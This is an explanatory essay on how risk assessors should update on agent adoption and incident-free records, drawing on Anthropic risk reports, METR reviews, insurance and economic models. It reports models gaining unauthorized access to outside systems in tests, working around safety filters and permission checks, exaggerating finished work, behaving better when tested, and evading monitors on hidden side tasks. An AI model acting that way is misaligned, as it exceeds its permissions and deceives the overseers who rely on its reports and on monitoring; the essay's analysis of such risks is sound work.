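A year without a disaster may be only weak evidence that Willison was too pessimistic about the way people use agents. The space shuttle flew for nearly five years before Challenger was lost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a disaster in 2026 was 50% if Willison was right about the danger and 5% if he was too pessimistic. A year without one then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 ÷ 0.5, or 1.9, and raises the probability that he was too pessimistic from 50% to about 66%. If the chance was only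 20% even if he was right, the ratio is about 1.2 and the probability rises to 54%.

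## How should an AI risk assessor update on expert uptake of agents?

Professional risk assessors also have to decide how strongly a period without incidents suggests that a technology is safe, and a few have published their reasoning. The most detailed examples are Anthropic's reports on its own models and the reviews of those reports by METR, the nonprofit that timed programmers with and without AI. In its reports, Anthropic estimates the risk that a model, acting on its own, will contribute significantly to a later catastrophe, for instance by tampering with safety research or planting weaknesses in important code. Anthropic first called this sabotage risk and later misalignment risk, a misaligned model being one that acts against its developers' intentions.

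### What assessors have done

Anthropic's pilot report on Claude Opus 4 (October 2025) rated the sabotage risk as very low but "not completely negligible". Anthropic left out most evidence from after the model's release because it wanted an argument that would also cover later models of similar ability. That was reasonable, since a new model has no public record at release. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was low and recommended that Anthropic put more effort into gathering and documenting incidents if it wanted to use their absence as evidence.

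Experience in use played a larger part in Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic argued that people had used its earlier models so widely, including for important work, that somebody would probably have noticed warning signs if one of them had consistently pursued harmful goals. Nobody had noticed any, and the new model was similar to the earlier ones. Anthropic acknowledged that a model waiting for a good opportunity would leave the same clean record, but thought this very unlikely unless earlier models had tried it and visibly failed. Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in February 2026, rated the risk "very low but not negligible".

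In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) gave this argument less weight for Claude Mythos Preview because the model was so much more capable than the last. The update rated the risk as very low, but higher than for previous models. This adjustment was sound because the track record of earlier models is good evidence only about models similar to them.

In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), METR agreed with the rating for Opus 4.6 but found much of the argument weak. It worried that the model could recognize tests and behave better during them, and that Anthropic had little evidence about the limits of the model's abilities. METR wrote that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks "without major incidents or dramatic new capability demonstrations".

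METR was right to count those weeks as evidence, though they reveal more about the model's abilities than about its goals. Many people were trying to get the most out of the model, and anyone who got it to do something startling had good reason to publicize it. But a model with dangerous goals might have hidden them. Suppose such a model had a 20% chance of causing a major public incident in its first few weeks, and a safe one had a 1% chance. The absence of an incident then favors the safe model by a likelihood ratio of 0.99 ÷ 0.80, or about 1.24.

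At least one incident had already gone unnoticed by then. In January 2026 an early version of Opus 4.6 gained unauthorized access to an outside computer system during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic discovered this only in August, while assembling transcripts for METR (Anthropic, 2026). METR's statement was still accurate because it was about public use, but an assessor in March could easily have overestimated the share of incidents that would come to light.

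### Why the rating rose

On 24 July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 still described the alignment risk from Fable 5, the company's most capable generally available model, as very low. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models had broken into real systems during tests. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its rating from "very low" to "low" on 14 August.

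Anthropic raised the rating because of "recent incident disclosures related to model behavior in cybersecurity evaluations", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Anthropic said its arguments probably still supported "very low", but it was less certain. Senior staff had argued on both sides.

Finding out that you have missed failures is new evidence, although The Next Web describes the change as a response to uncertainty instead. The discovery affects how much reassurance you should take from having seen no failures before. As with leaded petrol, finding no harm is reassuring only if somebody would probably have found it. Suppose an assessor starts with a 10% probability of danger. If monitoring had a 90% chance of revealing the danger, finding nothing lowers the probability to 1.1%. If monitoring had only a 50% chance,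 finding nothing lowers it to 5.3%. An assessor who revises that chance from 90% to 50% should therefore raise the estimated probability of danger almost fivefold, even if the models behave no worse than before.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) similarly objected that Anthropic relied on the claim that it would notice seriously misaligned behaviour, yet had overlooked the break-ins until events at OpenAI prompted it to search old records. He agreed that "low" was the better rating given this uncertainty.

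The increase from "very low" to "low" fits the evidence, but nobody can say whether it was large enough, because neither rating has a number attached. In 2025, Anthropic said it did not understand the possible routes to catastrophe well enough for its staff to agree on a number.

The August report also corrected an older rating. For eleven months, the filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping anyone make a biological weapon did not run on conversations with the outside contractors who rate and test the models. About 50,000 people had this unfiltered access and generated around 133 million exchanges. The setting that disabled the filters also disabled the logging, so the lack of reported problems was no evidence of safety. Anthropic searched the transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse, but it still raised its February rating for this risk from "very low" to "low" and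 concluded that other unknown problems were now more likely.

| Date | Main model assessed | Anthropic's rating of sabotage or misalignment risk | Part played by experience in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Very low, but not completely negligible | Mostly left out |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible | Supports the rating, through earlier models |
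| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models | Same argument, with less weight |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model | Low | Newly found incidents reduce confidence |
| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Low | Slightly weaker, because staff had used the model less |

### Adoption also increases exposure

In these assessments, wide use can increase the risk as well as provide evidence about it. In its February report, Anthropic considered sabotage very unlikely if models did only work that people closely reviewed, but highly plausible if they routinely did the work of senior engineers with little oversight. METR wanted the argument for Opus 4.6 to be explicit about its assumption that no other major AI developer was using Claude at scale. If one were, the case against sabotage at other AI companies would be much weaker. Adoption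 by these developers, who are among the most sophisticated users a model could have, would therefore have made METR more worried.

Suppose a wave of adoption halves the probability that agents have some hidden defect, but also gives them ten times as much work that the defect could damage. The expected damage then rises fivefold, and an assessor who reports only the probability would make the change look like an improvement.

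### The case for a large update

The people who build agents see things that outsiders do not, such as failed training runs, internal incident reports and unreleased models. Anthropic's staff rely heavily on its strongest models for coding and other work on the company's own systems. If agents often destroyed files or leaked passwords, these people would be among the first to find out and to suffer.

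Expert users do notice ordinary failures. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 lists faults that the company's staff found while working with the model. The model often states guesses as facts when it could easily check them, exaggerates how much of a task it has finished and ignores important instructions. Reckless actions had become less common, and most of the related problems involved the model destroying its own work. Automated monitoring also caught it working around safety filters or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the responses monitored.

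Companies with very different systems have also adopted agents, and each learns from its own experience whether agents cause accidents. Suppose frequent accidents would give each company a 14% chance of withdrawing its agents within a year, and no company would withdraw safe ones. If twenty companies judge independently and all still use agents after a year, the likelihood ratio in favor of safety is 1 ÷ 0.86²⁰, or about 20. Their combined experience can therefore be strong evidence even if no single company is very observant.

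That experience is hard to dismiss as a product of competition. A company may put up with bugs that annoy its customers in order to ship faster, but it gains nothing from an agent that wrecks more of the company's work than it completes.

### The case for a small update

Twenty companies that adopt agents may all use models from the same two or three suppliers. Each company can discover independently that an agent deletes files, but if a model has a flaw that appears only in rare circumstances, every company using that model is exposed to it and none may have encountered it yet. The companies may also have read the same assurances from the supplier before adopting the agents.

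Even insiders' opinions may not be independent. To show that Opus 4.6 was not too capable, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom believed that the model could be made to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. METR pointed out that five of them had originally said this was likely or already possible, then changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. They may have misunderstood the question or been too optimistic at first, but METR thought the follow-up might have put pressure on them. A survey provides weaker evidence if respondents know which answers will prompt a follow-up than if they answer independently.

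Users also bear only part of the harm an agent could do, so they might know that it endangers strangers and still be better off using it.

The clearest reason to update only slightly is that people use AI while warning that it could be catastrophic. *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a survey of 272 AI experts, who judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk had at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. The survey doesn't show how many of them use agents, but Anthropic both uses them and worries about them. The company used Mythos Preview more autonomously than any earlier model and also rated it as riskier. By August, Claude was writing a large majority of the code merged into the company's products, and the risk rating had risen again. An outsider who watched only usage would have become more confident in the models' safety while Anthropic was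 becoming less confident.

These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because the case for a large update is mostly about accidents, while the case for a small one is mostly about other harms. The main disagreement is about sabotage. Users should have seen clumsy attempts by now if a dangerous model would make them before it succeeded, but they might have seen nothing if it could recognize tests and wait.

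### A procedure

An assessor can avoid most of the confusion by working through the following steps for each hazard.

1. Name the hazard precisely enough that the claim could be wrong. "Agents are dangerous" is too vague. "At least one user in a thousand will lose important files to an agent this year" is not.
2. Ask whether the adopters would see the harm and whether they would bear it. If they would do neither, their adoption has a likelihood ratio close to 1, however clever they are.
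3. Count independent judgements instead of adopters. People who copied a colleague, obeyed an employer or relied on the same supplier's test count together as roughly one.
4. Assess the operating record separately. Find out on how many occasions the harm could have happened, and how likely somebody was to notice and report it.
5. Multiply the prior odds of safety by both likelihood ratios. Then consider how much harm would follow if the hazard is real, given how widely people now use the technology.

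The last multiplication can count the same evidence twice. If a bank adopts an agent because other banks have used it for a year without trouble, that year should be counted in the operating record, and the bank's decision adds only what it found out for itself. Early adopters had no record to rely on, so their decisions can contribute more to the adoption ratio.

### Five hazards

Suppose an assessor starts with a 10% probability that a given hazard is serious, so the odds of safety are 9 to 1. For prompt and visible accidents, suppose that adoption and the operating record together have a likelihood ratio of 20 in favor of safety. The odds rise to 180 to 1, and the probability that the hazard is serious falls to about 0.6%. For a rare or delayed hazard, the ratio might be 1.05. The odds then rise only to 9.45 to 1, and the probability is still about 9.6%.

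All the ratios in the table are illustrations, not measurements.

| Hazard | Would users see it? | Would users bear it? | Likelihood ratio | Probability of danger, starting at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents, such as deleted files | Usually at once | Mostly | 20 | 0.6% |
| Attacks, such as prompt injection | Only after an attack, and not always then | Partly | 1.5 | 6.9% |
| Harm to third parties | Only if the victims trace it and complain | Only through lawsuits or lost reputation | 1.3 | 7.9% |
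| Rare sabotage by a model | Probably not, if the model hides it | Along with everyone else | 1.05 | 9.6% |
| Slow social harms, such as loss of skills | Not for years | Only a small share | 1.02 | 9.8% |

If the five hazards are independent, the chance that at least one is serious falls from 41% to 30%. Accidents account for more than half of that drop. An assessor who treated safety as a single question and applied the ratio of 20 to every hazard would get 2.7%, less than a tenth of the correct figure.

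The ratios for attacks and harm to third parties could be higher where adopters tested for those hazards before they deployed an agent.

The ratio of 1.05 for sabotage is the most disputable. It means that a sabotaging model would have had only about a 5% chance of being exposed by now. Someone persuaded by Anthropic's argument that clumsy attempts would come first might put that chance at 50%, which gives a ratio of 2 and a 5.3% probability of danger.

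Monitoring could narrow this disagreement. In March, METR recommended that Anthropic extend its monitoring from 10% of Claude Code use to nearly all of it. Suppose the monitor recognizes four out of five sabotage attempts it examines. With 10% coverage, it has an 8% chance of catching a single attempt and an 81% chance of catching at least one of twenty. A clean record is then good evidence against frequent attempts but weak evidence against a single attempt, with a likelihood ratio of only 1.09. With full coverage, that ratio would be 5.

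The monitor has to be good enough, though, and models are getting better at avoiding detection. In one test of hidden side tasks, Mythos 5.1 succeeded unnoticed in 22% of attempts when it didn't reason first and in about 14% when it did. Mythos Preview, tested against an older monitor, succeeded in 15% of attempts in both settings.

### Better evidence than adoption

An assessor can often learn more from the precautions users take than from whether they use an agent. If a company's security staff let an agent edit test code but keep it away from customers' records, an outsider learns which use they think is more dangerous.

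Decisions to stop or hold back can also be informative, as they were when doctors gave up cigarettes, but an assessor needs to know the reason. In August 2026, Anthropic had an unreleased model, Model 2, that was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it does not intend to release. If that is why Model 2 was held back, the decision is no evidence of danger. Axios also reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities. That is much better evidence, because OpenAI gave a specific hazard as its reason and the delay presumably cost it money.

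Incident counts become useful when they come with a denominator. Anthropic found its first three break-ins by searching about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which Claude could have reached the internet, which is roughly one break-in per 47,000 tests. These were hacking exercises, so the rate is a poor guide to ordinary programming. Interpreting it also requires knowing what the tests were. In a letter to the company, the office of US congressman Greg Casar (2026) asked what period, which models and which kinds of test the count covered, and whether there were any other incidents. The January incident was another, in transcripts the search had missed, so both the numerator and the denominator were too small.

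Independent tests are the best evidence about hazards that ordinary use seldom reveals, because testers can create the situations in which a failure would occur. But the testers must be free to report unfavourable results. For its March review, METR had access to an unredacted report and answers to more than two dozen questions, but Anthropic could veto publication. Such a veto could keep unfavourable reviews from the public, though a favourable review is still some evidence, since the reviewer may have reached the same conclusion without the veto. Anthropic reduced this risk by letting METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if none had appeared. METR said it wanted future agreements to allow redactions but not a veto.

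An assessor can learn from incident counts and from users abandoning agents only after harm has happened. For a hazard that could be catastrophic the first time, the assessor has to rely mainly on tests and on precautions that would still work if the tests were wrong.

### What insurers do about AI

Insurers pay for harms that users might ignore, including harm to third parties who sue. In 1918, insurers' refusal to cover asbestos workers was better evidence about the safety of asbestos than its popularity was. Some insurers are now wary of AI. In November 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude liabilities involving AI from some policies, though AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions at that time. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions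 for generative AI in January 2026.

An insurer may exclude a risk without expecting it to cause much harm. Insurers set prices from past claims, and AI agents have hardly any. Insurers also worry about losses that happen together. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that the industry could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company, but not one AI supplier's mistake that caused thousands of losses at once. Insurers usually exclude wars for a similar reason, even in countries where war is unlikely.

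Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of insurers would exclude a new technology if it were dangerous, and 60% would exclude it even if it were safe, because nobody has the data to price it. An exclusion then has a likelihood ratio (safe to dangerous) of 0.75 and raises the probability of danger from 10% to about 13%. That change is small, but insurers also worry about simultaneous losses, a hazard that adoption figures don't measure. A thousand companies using the same model may each regard an accident as bearable without considering that they could all have it on the same day.

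Insurance prices would be more informative than exclusions. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and in 2025 underwriters at Lloyd's of London began covering losses from faulty AI tools through a company called Armilla. If an insurer charged the same company more to cover prompt injection than deleted files, that would show how it ranked the two hazards with its own money at stake. Prices would still reveal little about slow social harms, because an insurer pays only when somebody can make a claim.

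### How fast to adopt when use reveals harm

An assessor who finds the evidence weak still has to advise on what to do in the meantime. Waiting may bring better evidence, but some harms become apparent only when people use the technology. Two economic models reach different conclusions about whether to wait, mainly because their assumptions differ about where the information comes from.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman imagine a new technology that makes many sectors of the economy more productive but may also lead to a disaster. Society does not know at first whether the technology is dangerous, but grows more confident that it is safe the longer no disaster occurs. In their main model, this learning happens regardless of how many sectors have adopted the technology. Some sectors could not switch back after a disaster. The best policy is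 therefore to adopt gradually at first and speed up as confidence grows.

They find that if the damage grows with the technology's productivity, faster progress can be a reason to adopt more slowly, because a more powerful technology could destroy more, which makes it more valuable to learn about the danger first. Unregulated companies adopt too fast when they do not bear all the damage. A rule that treats every sector alike helps but usually isn't enough, because sectors differ in how much harm they could do.

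In *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (2025), Joshua Gans assumes that regulators discover harms by watching people use AI in the real world. If few people use it, regulators learn little, so waiting mostly postpones the discovery. This generally favours faster adoption, especially if people can reverse it once a harm appears.

How much we learn from a period without disasters depends on whether disasters become more likely as use grows. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a technology is dangerous, and that a dangerous one would cause a visible disaster about once every ten years. If disasters are equally likely at any level of use, five years without one lower the probability of danger to 6.3%. If the rate of disasters is instead proportional to use, and only a tenth of the economy has adopted the technology, the same five years lower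 it only to 9.6%. A cautious society therefore learns as much as a bold one, at less risk, under the first assumption, but learns almost nothing under the second.

Each assumption is reasonable for some of the hazards in the table. Accidents with files fit Gans's model well, because users discover them quickly, the damage is limited and a company can withdraw an agent the same day. Rare sabotage and slow social harms fit it badly, because more use increases exposure to them without revealing much. Acemoglu and Lensman's caution suits these better, but only if the information comes from sources other than use. Waiting five years would achieve little if nobody tested models or improved monitors in that time. Prompt injection is in between, because researchers can learn a great deal by attacking agents in a laboratory before many people depend on them.

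An assessor could therefore support rapid adoption of agents for writing code that people test before using, and much slower adoption for running power stations or doing safety research with little supervision. The case for rapid adoption also depends on somebody collecting the results. Anthropic, for example, learned nothing about misuse from its contractors' unfiltered conversations until it searched the transcripts.

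Adoption can also become irreversible as it proceeds. METR's developers were already reluctant to work without AI, even for a study. A company that has reorganized its work around agents, and no longer employs enough people to do the work without them, cannot easily withdraw the agents when a harm appears. The argument for adopting quickly to learn is therefore strongest at the beginning, while people can still act on what they find.
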